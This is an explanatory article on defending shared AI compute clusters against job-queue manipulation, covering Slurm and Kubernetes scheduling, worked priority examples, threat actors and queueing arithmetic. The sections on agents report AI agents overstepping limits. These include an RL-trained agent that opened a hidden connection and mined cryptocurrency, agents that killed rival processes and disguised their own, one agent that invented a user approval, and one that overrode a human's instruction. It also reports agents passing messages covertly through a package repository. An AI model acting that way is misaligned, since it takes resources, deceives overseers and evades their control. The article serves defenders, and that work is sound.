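# Protecting Shared AI Compute Clusters from Manipulated Job Queues

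## How a shared AI cluster decides what runs

An AI compute cluster is a group of networked computers, most of them fitted with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for modern machine learning. Companies, universities, cloud providers and armed forces run such clusters, and several tenants, which can be people, teams or customers, usually share each one. Tenants submit jobs, such as training runs, evaluations, or model servers, which are programs that keep a finished model ready to answer users. Tenants often ask for more than the machines can do at once, so jobs wait in a queue, and software called the cluster scheduler picks which waiting job starts, when, and on which machines. Queue manipulation means changing those outcomes in ways the cluster's operator did not intend. Someone who manipulates the queue can delay a rival's training run, take machines away from a public service,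 or place a hostile job on the same machine as a sensitive one.

Organisations accept this exposure because GPUs are expensive and research demand comes in bursts. *Gandiva* (Xiao, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018), which describes an experimental scheduler, puts the price of a cloud machine with a GPU at nearly ten times that of an ordinary one. One common way of tuning a model, which the same paper describes, is to launch 128 training jobs, run each briefly, kill the half with the lowest accuracy, and repeat. A team working like that may need many GPUs on Monday and hardly any on Friday. Google Cloud's *Implement a Job queuing system with quota sharing between namespaces on GKE* describes how one team can leave part of its allotment unused while another team's jobs wait. Pooling the machines fixes that, but it makes every tenant's work depend on how the others behave and on the software that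 ranks their jobs.

### One training job, from submission to accounting

The path a job takes is easiest to see in Slurm, an open-source scheduler long used on scientific supercomputers. Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on two machines for four hours. She connects to a login node, a machine set aside for preparing and submitting work, and runs a command that specifies the number of machines, a time limit and the program to run. The command sends her request to the controller. The *Quick Start Administrator Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, describes the controller as the machine that queues jobs, monitors the other machines and allocates resources.

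The controller must identify the sender of each request. By default, Slurm uses a small service called MUNGE, which attaches a credential with the sender's user and group identity to each message. SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* explains that every machine in the cluster holds the same secret key, which MUNGE uses to create and check these credentials. The identity attached to a job is therefore reliable only if that key stays secret.

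The next step is admission control, which accepts, changes or refuses a job before it can compete for resources. According to SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide*, plug-ins installed by the site may first rewrite the request. The controller then checks that the job's options are valid for the user, including the limits and the choice of partition. A partition is a named group of machines with its own rules, in effect a separate queue. The researcher almost immediately receives a set of machines, a notice that her job is waiting, or an error.

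A quota limits how much a tenant may hold at once or use over a period, and what happens at the limit depends on the type of quota. According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, a tenant at its maximum number of running jobs can still submit new ones, which wait in the queue. If a tenant reaches its maximum number of submitted jobs, Slurm rejects any more. If an account uses up its total GPU-minutes, Slurm kills its running jobs. Slurm enforces the limits recorded for users and accounts only if the administrator has turned enforcement on. It is off by default, so someone checking a cluster's defences may find quotas in the database that have no effect.

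If the job has to wait, Slurm gives it a priority, a number that places it in the queue. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* sets the number out as a weighted sum, which in shortened form is:

priority = (age weight × age factor) + (fair-share weight × fair-share factor) + (size weight × size factor) + (partition weight × partition factor) + (service-class weight × service-class factor) − nice value

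Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the administrator chooses the weights. The age factor grows as a job waits. By default, the size factor is higher for jobs that ask for more machines. Users can set a nice value to move their own jobs down the queue, but only privileged users can use it to move a job up.

On many clusters, fair-share settles the order. It lowers the priority of tenants who have recently used more than their allotted share, though a heavy user's job still starts if the machines would otherwise be idle. Past use counts for less over time. With Slurm's default half-life of seven days, 100 hours of use count as 50 after a week and 25 after two. Slurm counts CPU time by default, so the administrator of a GPU cluster has to set billing weights. Otherwise, a job that holds eight GPUs and a few CPU cores will look small. Local policy can override all of this. According to *How Job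 Priority Works*, NC State University counts fair-share about ten times as much as waiting time among ordinary jobs, but on hardware that partner groups have a stake in, the partners' jobs go first regardless of other factors.

Slurm first considers jobs that can preempt others, then jobs with an advance reservation, then jobs in higher-tier partitions, and only then compares priority numbers. Anyone who audits only those numbers will miss three stronger ways to get a job considered sooner.

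When the researcher's turn comes, Slurm chooses machines for her, taking into account the network between machines and the layout inside each one. Placement can affect speed. Xiao and colleagues trained an image model, VGG16, on two GPUs in the same computer. With the GPUs attached to different processors, it ran at 60% of the speed it reached when they shared an internal switch. Another model, ResNet-50, ran equally fast either way. Placement also determines which tenants' jobs run on the same machine or GPU, which is called co-location. After Slurm chooses, the controller issues a signed credential that lists the resources, the compute machines check the signature, and her program starts under her own user identity.

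A scheduler may stop a running job to make room for another, which is called preemption. According to SchedMD's *Preemption*, Slurm can cancel the stopped job, put it back in the queue, or suspend it and resume it later. A suspended job still occupies memory. Preemption is off by default, and if an administrator turns it on, the default warning time is zero.

The job ends when the program finishes, when someone cancels it or when its time limit runs out. If the job is cancelled or overdue, the controller has each machine signal the program to stop, wait a set interval, and then kill any processes still running. If the site keeps an accounting database, Slurm writes separate records for the job and its steps. It uses those records to calculate the fair-share factor, so past usage affects the order of later jobs in the queue.

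### Kubernetes, Kueue, Volcano and Ray

Kubernetes is a general platform for running software in containers and was not designed around batch work. It runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers on the same machine. For a long time, its job software created pods independently of one another. This is fine for a website but works poorly for distributed training, because a run spread over many GPUs makes no progress until every part is up. In the blog post *Workload-Aware Scheduling in Kubernetes 1.36*, helayoty describes a run that needs 512 GPUs, in which 400 workers hold their GPUs idle while 112 wait for theirs.

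The remedy is gang scheduling, which starts all parts of a distributed job together or not at all. Kubernetes' *KEP-5547*, a design proposal, gives this need as its reason for changing how jobs work. Kubernetes (2026) moved its own gang scheduling interfaces to beta in version 1.37 in September, so operators have needed an add-on for most of the platform's life. SchedMD's *Gang Scheduling* uses the same term for letting two or more jobs take turns on the same machines, so an auditor who reads "gang scheduling enabled" in a Slurm configuration can't tell from it whether all parts of a job start together.

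Kueue is one such add-on. It works ahead of the ordinary scheduler, holding a job suspended, with no pods, until it can reserve quota for the whole job. Kueue's *Concepts* uses "admission" for the point when the job may start and its pods are created. Other software then places the pods. The cloud provider Verda installs Kueue on all its Kubernetes clusters. In an example from Verda's *Job queueing (Kueue)*, a user submits twelve jobs of eight GPUs each against a quota of sixteen GPUs, so two start and ten wait. A defender should notice from the same page that Verda's default quota is so large that it stops nothing until the customer sets a real one, and that in Verda's set-up a job without the queue's label bypasses Kueue entirely.

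Kueue also has cohorts, which *Cluster Queue* describes as groups of queues that can borrow each other's unused quota. If preemption is on, the owner can get its quota back by evicting the borrower's jobs. Volcano, which is itself a batch scheduler, has similar features. Its *Queue Resource Management* lists nested queues, borrowing, reclaiming, preemption and a quota for each tenant.

Ray is a framework for spreading a Python program over many machines, and it has its own scheduler for the pieces of that program. It often runs on machines that Slurm or Kubernetes has already allocated, so Ray schedules work within a job while Slurm or Kubernetes divides the cluster among tenants.

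Slurm has the clearest usage figures. NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm* reports that Slurm runs on over 65% of the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. When NVIDIA announced its purchase of SchedMD, it said Slurm ran on more than half of the top 10 and of the top 100. Both figures come from Slurm's owner, and the TOP500 leans towards scientific machines, so they are weak evidence of how widely commercial AI clusters use Slurm. NVIDIA also calls Kubernetes the standard platform for managing GPU infrastructure at scale, but this isn't a measure of its use. There are no firm usage figures for Kueue, Volcano or Ray. The categories also overlap, since NVIDIA runs Slurm inside Kubernetes on clusters of more than 8,000 GPUs. An operator who does the same has to protect two sets of scheduling controls.

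### Four machines, five waiting jobs

In this example, a cluster has four identical machines. At noon, a long job has just finished and all four are idle. Five jobs are waiting in one partition. The vision team's quota limits it to two machines at once, and the other teams have no quota. The priority weights come from SchedMD's sample configuration: 10,000 for fair-share, 1,000 for size, and 1,000 for age, which reaches its maximum after two weeks. The fair-share factors are invented.

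| Waiting job | Machines | Time limit | Days waited | Fair-share points | Age points | Size points | Priority | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision training | 2 | 4 h | 7 | 7,000 | 500 | 500 | 8,000 | 12:00 |
| Language training | 4 | 6 h | 3.5 | 6,500 | 250 | 1,000 | 7,750 | 16:00 |
| Vision test | 1 | 3 h | 0 | 7,000 | 0 | 250 | 7,250 | 22:00 |
| Robotics training | 1 | 8 h | 14 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 5,250 | 22:00 |
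| Speech test | 1 | 2 h | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 250 | 3,250 | 12:00 |

Vision training has the highest priority and takes two machines at noon. Language training comes next and needs all four machines, so it cannot start. Slurm's quick scheduling pass then stops, because it starts nothing behind a waiting job in the same partition. This is called head-of-line blocking.

Backfill relieves the blockage by letting a short job run early in a gap, provided it does not delay the jobs ahead of it. SchedMD's *Scheduling Configuration Guide* describes a separate pass, run every 30 seconds by default, that goes down the queue in priority order and works out when each job could begin. Language training can begin at 16:00, when vision training reaches its time limit, so the scheduler reserves all four machines from then until 22:00. The vision test would fit in the gap, but it would put the vision team over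 its quota by giving it a third machine. Robotics training has waited two weeks and a machine is free, but it would run until 20:00 and overlap the reservation. The speech test has the lowest priority of the five jobs, but it starts within the first minute because it needs only two hours and can finish before the reservation begins.

The two long waits have different causes, which an administrator handling complaints would need to tell apart. The vision test waits because of a rule about its owner. If borrowing had been allowed, the test would have started at noon, and the cluster would have wasted three machine-hours before 16:00 instead of six. Robotics training waits because its owner declared that it would run for eight hours. If the owner had declared four, it would also have started at noon, and Slurm would have stopped it at 16:00 if it had not finished.

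Gang scheduling matters for the language training job because it starts all four parts together. If the parts could have started separately, two of them would have taken the free machines at noon and sat idle for four hours, and the speech test would have started at 22:00.

Suppose the operator has enabled preemption, and at 13:00 an urgent half-hour job that needs two machines arrives in a higher tier. One machine is idle. To free another, Slurm stops the speech test, which is smaller than vision training and so comes first among the candidates. If Slurm suspends the test, it resumes at 13:30 and finishes at 14:30. If Slurm puts it back in the queue, it starts over and finishes at about 15:30, losing an hour of computing. If Slurm cancels it, the speech team has to notice and submit it again.

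### The second queue, inside the model server

A cluster scheduler treats a model server as just another job, one that may hold its GPUs for weeks. The scheduler has no information about the people sending requests to the model. Those requests wait in a second queue inside the server, where an inference scheduler picks which ones the GPU processes at each step. Memory is often the scarce resource. A language model writes its answer one token (a fragment of a word) at a time, and for each request the server stores intermediate results in GPU memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. A request takes up more of the cache as its answer grows. When the cache fills up, new requests wait, and the server may have to remove one it has already started.

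Early servers handled requests in fixed batches, so a one-line answer waited for the longest answer in its batch. Continuous batching fixed this by adding and removing requests at every generation step, but it does not prevent head-of-line blocking, where a request that cannot start holds up those behind it. For example, a cache with room for 100,000 tokens might have 90,000 in use when the next request in the queue needs 30,000. Fifty short questions of 200 tokens each, waiting behind that request, would all fit in the free space, but a server that strictly follows arrival order makes them wait. For each of those users, the time to first token, the delay before any of the answer appears, keeps growing, while the cluster scheduler reports a healthy running job. Attackers can cause such blockages on purpose, and cluster-level priorities do not stop them.

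### Congestion and manipulation

In computer security, availability means that a service answers in time, and integrity means that its models and answers are correct and unaltered. Interference with a queue mostly hurts availability, since its direct effect is delay, but it can also hurt integrity. If the evaluation that should have caught a faulty model never runs, and the operator releases the model anyway, users get wrong answers even though the service responds promptly. Placing a job beside a hostile tenant can also hurt integrity, because a tenant on the same hardware may be able to tamper with the resources they share.

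Long waits alone don't show that someone has manipulated the queue, though. In the week before a conference deadline, six teams may submit honest jobs with accurate time limits and fill the cluster for days. This is congestion, and the remedy is more machines or better rules. Manipulation can produce the same waiting times, but it differs in the purpose of the jobs and the method someone used to move them in the queue.

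Whether an action counts as manipulation sometimes depends on its purpose. A team that floods the queue with work it does not need, to keep another team off the machines, uses only the ordinary submission command. Each job is valid and may be within quota, and only the reason for submitting it is wrong. In other cases the method settles the question and motive hardly matters, because nobody uses a stolen administrator's account to change another tenant's priority, or edits the accounting records behind fair-share, as part of normal work. False declarations fall between these cases, as when a robotics team requests four hours for a job it expects to take eight. Many users would call that playing the system, and some operators would not mind, but it is still manipulation if the operator meant time limits to be truthful.

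The purpose of a queue manipulation is usually harder to establish than the control used to carry it out. A faulty script that resubmits a crashing job thousands of times has no real purpose, and an AI agent that submits jobs on someone's behalf may leave no reliable record of why it chose them. Submissions, priority changes and cancellations can all be traced if the operator keeps records of them. It therefore makes sense for a defender to ask first which control was used and who was entitled to use it, and to stop the script or agent before working out what it was trying to do.

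## Work out who can influence the queue

An operator who has listed who can use each queue control can more easily trace who used one and whether they were entitled to. Six controls cover most of what anyone can do to a queue. Volume is the number of jobs or requests someone sends. Declared needs are what the sender states about a job, such as its time limit and the GPUs it requires. Priority covers a job's priority number and anything else that puts it ahead of others, such as a higher-tier partition or the right to preempt. Cancellation means ending, suspending or stalling a job. Placement is the choice of which machine runs a job. Configuration means the scheduler's own rules and records, including its weights, quotas and usage accounts.

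The dependable way to learn who can influence the queue is to test what a real account of each type can do, because job titles are a poor guide. In Slurm, ordinary users can cancel only their own jobs, but anyone with administrator rights on a compute machine can end any program running there, and the scheduler may record only that a job failed. In Kubernetes, permission to delete jobs usually covers a whole namespace, the named compartment in which a team works, so teammates can often delete one another's runs.

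### People with an account

A selfish but legitimate user wants their own work done sooner and does not much care who waits. They control how much they submit and what needs they declare, and they can choose any partition or service class open to them and request particular hardware. The robotics team in the four-machine example would lose little by understating its run time if its program saves its progress, because it could finish the work in a second job. Other users request eight GPUs and use two because measuring the real need is a chore, and the scheduler counts the six idle GPUs as busy. Someone who belongs to two projects may have two quotas.

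Enforced quotas that follow a person across projects deal with much of this. It also helps to count all the GPUs a job holds toward fair-share usage, even idle ones, and to regularly compare what tenants request with what they use. Operators can do all of this without judging anyone's motives.

A hostile tenant can influence the queue in the same ways to harm others or steal computing. Suppose a tenant who has not used the four-machine cluster for weeks submits four one-machine jobs just before noon, each with a 24-hour time limit. Such a tenant can have the maximum fair-share factor, worth 10,000 points. Each job then scores 10,250, outranks vision training's 8,000, and occupies a machine until noon the next day. A quota of two machines would let vision training start on time. But language training needs all four machines, so it would still wait until at least noon the next day, 20 hours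 after its 16:00 start time. Large gang-scheduled jobs are the easiest to delay because one occupied machine is enough to block them, so a cap on time limits matters as much as a quota.

Theft of compute is better documented than sabotage. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined AI applications on Hugging Face and Replicate, two sites where people publish models and run programs built on them. It identified 43 applications containing cryptocurrency-mining code, 42 on Hugging Face and one on Replicate. The Replicate application offered to enlarge images and was set up to mine on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Some of the others mined while the platform was still building the application, when checks that cover only running programs would miss them. The number of applications does not show how many GPU-hours the miners took. These cases give cluster operators reason to meter and monitor the build stage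 as strictly as the jobs themselves, and to limit which outside addresses a job can contact.

Someone with stolen credentials can do whatever the account's owner can, and the scheduler can't tell the two apart. With a researcher's password, an intruder can cancel that researcher's runs and use up their quota. With an administrator's password on a Slurm cluster, they could use the shared MUNGE key to pose as any user. Short-lived credentials, a second login factor and separate accounts for administrative work all reduce the damage, and they also help against the wider trade in stolen AI access.

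Old access that nobody removed can do as much harm. A Hong Kong news report, *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), describes a case published by China's top prosecutors. In July and August 2024, a Beijing company told its AI short-drama department three times to move its data to another cluster, after which the department would lose its right to use the old one. An engineer surnamed Wang acknowledged the notice. On 3 September he logged in to the old cluster with his existing password and used top-level administrator rights to delete a directory belonging to the AI game department.

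Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later. By then, 89 terabytes of data were gone, including training material and the department's own models, and its AI training had stopped. Wang said he had thought the files were useless. Prosecutors concluded that he was clearing storage for models he had agreed to run for an acquaintance on the company's machines. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court rejected his appeal. Queue rules would not have stopped him because he didn't need to submit a job. The company could have closed the old accounts on the day of the move, and an engineer in one department did not need permission to delete another's files.

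### Operators, outsiders and AI agents

An insider with operator rights can use all six levers on anyone's jobs, and changing the configuration is the least conspicuous. If an operator cut the fair-share weight in the four-machine example from 10,000 to 1,000, vision training would score 1,700 and language training 1,900. Language training would then take all four machines, delaying the start of vision training from 12:00 to 18:00. An auditor looking for altered or cancelled jobs would find none, because the operator would have changed only the weight.

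Somebody has to hold these rights, so the defender aims to make their use visible and hard to carry out alone. A second person can approve configuration changes, each operator can use a personal account, and the cluster can send its logs to a machine where the operators cannot edit them.

Schedulers and frameworks accept jobs over the network, and some installations leave that interface open to the internet without a login. An outsider can then submit jobs and perhaps cancel other people's, because an interface that does not identify its callers cannot check who owns each job. Tenant quotas fail for the same reason. Each job also runs with the service's own rights, which may include changing the configuration. Flaws in the scheduler software can give outsiders the same access even where logins are required, and the October 2026 intrusion involving Ray is a recent reason to check. The remedy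 is to keep the interface on a private network, require authentication, and test the setup by trying to connect from outside.

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. Researchers increasingly let agents launch training runs, watch them and stop the bad ones. An agent usually works under a person's account, so it can influence the queue in the same ways that person can, but much faster. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time.

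*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that sent requests 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs.

A quota on running jobs does not stop such a flood, because the scheduler still has to process each request to refuse it, so an operator also needs a limit on requests per second. Each agent should have its own identity, so that the operator can stop it without locking out its owner. Agents should also need a person's approval to cancel anything they did not start. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but adds that the forum's success would depend on how people instruct the agents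 and how readily the underlying model cooperates.

The table sets the six actors against the six levers. It assumes that the operator has switched on quotas and permission checks.

| Actor | Volume | Declared needs | Priority | Cancellation | Placement | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish user | Up to quota | Yes | Classes open to the user | Own jobs | Can request hardware | No |
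| Hostile tenant | Up to quota | Yes | Classes open to the tenant | Own jobs | Can request hardware | No |
| Holder of stolen credentials | Owner's quota | Yes | Same as owner | Owner's jobs; all jobs with an administrator's account | Same as owner | Only with an administrator's account |
| Insider with operator rights | No effective limit | Yes | Any job | Any job | Any machine | Yes |
| Outsider at an exposed interface | Often no quota | Yes | Seldom | Often any job sent through that interface | Machines behind the interface | If the service's own account allows it |
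| AI agent | Account's quota, at machine speed | Yes | Same as its account | Same as its account, plus any program it can reach on a shared machine | Same as its account | Same as its account |

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and confirmed the dismissal in October, after posts about the case had spread on Chinese social media. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance confirmed interference with its model training tasks. The company called the rumours of 8,000 GPUs and losses in the tens of millions "seriously exaggerated", and said that its online business, commercial projects and large models were unaffected. Shine's *Former ByteDance intern wins NeurIPS award amid legal battle* adds that the damage was limited to one research project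 in ByteDance's commercial technology team.

ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million) in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court (Reuters in The Star, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*). The court awarded the company 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected its larger claim and its demand for a public apology, according to a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending on 13 October 2026. Press reports treat Tian's lost wages as additional to the 500,000 yuan, while Tian says the sum equals three years of his pay plus some of the company's legal costs. The finding of breach of contract does not establish how much training he disrupted.

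He admits to some of it. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which summarises a Bloomberg interview, reports that he admitted shutting down another intern's programs to free computing power for other researchers. In a podcast, he said he intervened about five times in ten days, using a program GPT had helped him write to stop or stall the runs. He said the other intern had been taking colleagues' resources and stopping their programs, and that complaints to a manager had changed nothing.

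Former teammates responded to the podcast with a much more serious account. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) retells it, with a warning that it is one side's statement. They allege that Tian interfered with their work for nearly five months, from March to the end of July 2024, first on a research project using fewer than 100 GPUs and then on a large video-generation project. They say he ended selected runs and made others fail in ways that looked like faulty hardware, while attending the meetings where the team tried to find the cause. These allegations go well beyond ByteDance's own statement, which describes a single project. Tian had not publicly answered the details by 15 October 2026.

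The two versions differ enormously in scale, but both involve cancelling jobs, and in neither was Tian an operator. If his version is right, two interns were ending colleagues' runs, which suggests that ordinary team members could cancel each other's work. If the teammates are right, he also logged in to a machine he had no permission to use, and the login records pointed to him because the only other people who had logged in were its owners. A system that ties each running job to its owner and logs every direct login to a compute machine would help in either case.

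虎嗅网 also objects to Tian's stated motive, because stalled runs keep their GPUs and so stalling frees none for anyone else. This matters to defenders too. A scheduler counts a hung job as running until its time limit, so the jobs queued behind it wait just as they would behind a legitimate one.

### Agents that misused access they already had

The clearest case involving an agent comes from Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts it according to how well it did. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team training ROME first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the violations came back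 at irregular intervals over several runs, and when the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training logs, it found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

The logs showed that the agent had, on its own initiative, opened a hidden remote connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address and diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining. Its tasks required neither action. The team regards this as a side effect of reinforcement learning with tools, which is plausible, but it does not report how many GPUs, hours or episodes were involved, so outsiders cannot judge the scale.

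Quotas and priorities were irrelevant to the mining because the scheduler had already granted those GPUs to a legitimate training job. A job that mines looks busy and healthy, and the alarm came from a firewall outside the agent's control. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers a check that compares an agent's recorded tool use with a list of permitted targets. This check could have flagged the remote connection if the agent had opened it through a tool that records destinations. It would have missed a connection opened inside a general command line, and GPU use that did not go through a tool. The same paper describes OpenAI agents that passed messages between separate tasks through a package repository meant for downloading software. A list of approved addresses would not have caught this, since the repository was on it, but read-only access would have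 prevented it. Jobs that an operator believes to be isolated may still share a service they can all write to.

Agents have also ended each other's work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one language model, reports on the company's monitoring of most of its internal traffic. In one instance, Mythos 5 agents working on maths problems had accidentally started in the same directory, with shared files and a shared limit on requests to an outside service. Many killed the others' processes, and some disguised their own to avoid being killed. Anthropic rates this behaviour as very rare. The case shows that agents can attack rival work without being asked to, but it is weak evidence of how often they would do so on a well-run cluster, because these agents were competing for files and request limits on a badly arranged test.

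The same monitoring found two smaller problems with approval. In one case, a helper agent cited its supervising agent's instruction as permission to edit a running job, although both agents had noted that the human had told them not to. In another, Mythos 5 invented a message from the user confirming a change to an experiment, and then made the change. An approval rule for cancelling or editing jobs is therefore reliable only if approvals arrive through a channel the agent cannot write to.

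Anthropic later staged such a conflict. It gave three copies of one model access to the same server for four hours and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling it about the others. Copies of every model tested began sabotaging one another, killing rival processes in loops and disabling each other's accounts. Across 120 runs per model, copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, while most conflicts between copies of two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or not at all. Some truces came only after one agent had locked the others out. The instructions made conflict inevitable, so these rates do not apply to ordinary clusters. The agents' methods could still be used there, because the agents needed administrator rights on a shared machine to lock each other out.

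A researcher wrote in a June 2026 post that an agent running on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had cancelled other agents' runs. This is the most direct parallel to a shared job queue, but it is an unconfirmed anecdote and should not influence a risk assessment.

None of these accounts mentions an altered priority or an edited quota. The people and agents involved killed processes, damaged or deleted files, or put GPUs they already held to another use. A scheduler's log would show mostly ordinary jobs that ran, hung or failed. Defenders who guarded only job submission would have missed nearly all of this misuse, though quiet changes to priority may also go unnoticed and unpublished.

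None of the cases involves a hostile state or criminal group manipulating a queue to degrade a military AI service, and there is no well-documented public example of one. This is weak reassurance, because armed forces have good reason to keep such an incident secret, and interference can be mistaken for a fault. According to the former teammates, skilled engineers at ByteDance spent two months treating deliberate interference as a technical fault.

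## Estimate what delay and lost work would do to an AI service

The harm a full queue would do depends on how busy the cluster already is, how long its jobs run, and how long the services that rely on it can wait. An operator can estimate most of this from the cluster's own records with a few lines of arithmetic.

### How extra load becomes waiting

The simplest model of a queue has one server, which handles one job at a time in order of arrival. Jobs arrive at random moments, and their lengths vary, with many short jobs and a few long ones. Utilisation, written ρ, is the share of time the server is busy. The average wait before a job starts is then:

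mean wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × mean job length

To see why, suppose the average job takes one hour and ρ jobs arrive per hour. A new job waits an average of one hour for each job already there. This includes the running job, because in this model the time a job still needs does not depend on how long it has run. The average number of jobs present is the arrival rate times the average time a job spends there, which is its wait W plus its own hour. So W = ρ(W + 1), which rearranges to W = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ).

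The average wait is 4 job lengths at 80% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, or 8, 18 and 38 hours for two-hour jobs. If a hostile tenant adds jobs worth 10% of the cluster's capacity, the average wait rises from 1 job length to 1.5 on a cluster that was 50% busy, and from about 6 to 19 on one that was 85% busy. The busier a cluster normally is, the less work an attacker has to add to do serious damage.

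The formula no longer applies above 100% utilization, because the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts. Suppose a cluster is normally 90% busy and a flood adds work equal to another 20% of its capacity for a day. Work now arrives 10% faster than the cluster can do it, so by the end of the day the backlog equals 2.4 hours of work for the whole cluster. Once the flood stops, the cluster has only 10% of its capacity to spare, so clearing the backlog takes another 24 hours. An operator who can identify the flood's waiting jobs and cancel them will recover much sooner.

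Long jobs delay other jobs more than short ones that use the same number of GPU-hours. If jobs arrive at random and one server runs them in order of arrival, the mean wait is the arrival rate times the average squared job length, divided by 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy. If every honest job takes one hour and the server is 80% busy, the mean wait is 2 hours. If a tenant then adds one-hour jobs that take up another 10% of the server's time, the wait rises to 4.5 hours. If the same load arrives as 24-hour jobs, the wait rises to 16 hours.

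### Where real clusters depart from the model

A cluster with many machines has much shorter waits than the one-server formula gives, at least for small jobs. With ten machines and jobs that need one each, the average wait is about 0.7 job lengths at 90% utilisation and 1.7 at 95%, so the extra five percentage points still more than double the wait. A job that needs all ten machines gets little of this benefit.

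The utilisation in the formula should be the share of GPUs that jobs hold, idle or not, rather than the share of computing capacity in use. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored a university research cluster of 319 GPUs for ten days in autumn 2024. The GPUs used 29% of their computing capacity on average. Putting 29% into the formula gives a wait of 0.4 job lengths, but the median wait was nearly 2 hours for jobs that asked for one GPU and 2 days for those that asked for several.

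Tasks can wait for hours even when a cluster has free GPUs. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed October 2024 data from an Alibaba cluster of 10,365 GPUs, where jobs held 74% of the A100 GPUs and 68% of the H800s. The median wait for a task that needed eight GPUs was still 4.8 hours, 2.7 times as long as for a one-GPU task. Some tasks also held their GPUs for a long time: 10% ran for more than 6.4 hours and 1% for more than 19.8 days.

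Arrivals aren't random either. *DeepShare* (2026) profiles a university cluster of 219 GPUs where 12 groups have fixed monthly quotas. People submit most jobs between 10:00 and 12:00 and between 14:00 and 18:00, and these bursts use up a group's quota. The group's jobs then wait while GPUs elsewhere are underused. Average compute utilisation over the week was 19.8%. On a cluster like this, an operator should apply the formula to each group's queue and to the busy hours, since a weekly average for the whole cluster hides both.

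In *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?*, Garénaux and Bodin (2026) studied two weeks of records from Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, one from October 2025 and one from March 2026. They defined a burst as a set of jobs that one user submitted to the same partition within five minutes, requesting the same number of cores and GPUs for each. Fewer than 150 bursts of over 100 jobs each made up 50% to 60% of all jobs. Within large bursts, the wait rose steadily with a job's position, so much of the delay fell on the later jobs of the user who caused it.

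This is tentatively good news for defenders. Garénaux and Bodin think the pattern comes from a mechanism that slows bulk submissions rather than from Jean Zay's fair-share rule, because that rule works over weeks and one user's later bursts did not wait longer as recorded usage grew. But any queue that runs a few of a user's jobs at a time would produce a similar pattern. The study also does not measure how much longer other users waited during a burst. Operators need that figure, and can get it by comparing other tenants' waits during past bursts with their waits at similar hours on quieter days.

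Declared run times, which backfill relies on, are another source of error. On the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues monitored, only about 20% of declared times were within a factor of two of the actual run time. A third of jobs ran until their limit stopped them, some intentionally. An operator who simulates an attack with declared times will therefore misjudge which gaps short jobs could fill.

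### Free GPUs that a large job cannot use

Suppose a cluster has 64 machines with eight GPUs each, and seven GPUs on every machine are busy. The 64 free GPUs are enough for eight jobs of eight GPUs each, but a job that needs all eight on one machine cannot start, because each machine has only one free. A dashboard that shows only the number of free GPUs does not show this problem, which is called fragmentation.

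Large jobs can also be delayed on a nearly empty cluster. Suppose a cluster has 64 machines with eight GPUs each. If 64 one-GPU jobs land on different machines, they hold an eighth of the GPUs and block every job that needs a whole machine. If they run for a day, the large jobs wait a day, although 448 GPUs are free. A scheduler that fills partly used machines first would put the small jobs on eight machines and leave 56 empty, but a tenant who can choose machines may be able to undo that packing. Operators should therefore track the number of empty machines and check which tenants can request a particular one.

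*COMPASS-ABS* (2026) simulates a blocked queue using data from a production trace. In a 90-minute window chosen as a case study, the job at the head of the queue needed more than 30 empty machines. Under the existing schedulers tested for comparison, only 20 to 30 were empty, and the queue stayed blocked for the whole window, although there were enough free GPUs in total for nearly all of that time. The paper's own scheduler moves running jobs to clear machines and cut the blocking to about ten minutes. That is a simulated result for the paper's own design, in a window picked to show the problem, but moving jobs is an established idea that Xiao and colleagues built into their 2018 scheduler, partly to gather free GPUs together.

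### Microsoft's trace of 96,260 jobs

The best-known evidence on why training jobs wait comes from *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019). They studied 75 days of logs, from October to December 2017, from Philly, Microsoft's internal service for training models. The logs cover 96,260 jobs from hundreds of users on thousands of GPUs. The researchers matched the scheduler's records with each job's own output and with hardware readings taken every minute.

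Philly gave each of 14 groups a GPU quota and lent unused GPUs to groups that wanted more. For a distributed job, the scheduler spent two or three minutes trying to collect all the GPUs close together. If it failed, it released the GPUs it held and tried again two minutes later. After a set number of attempts, it accepted GPUs that were more spread out.

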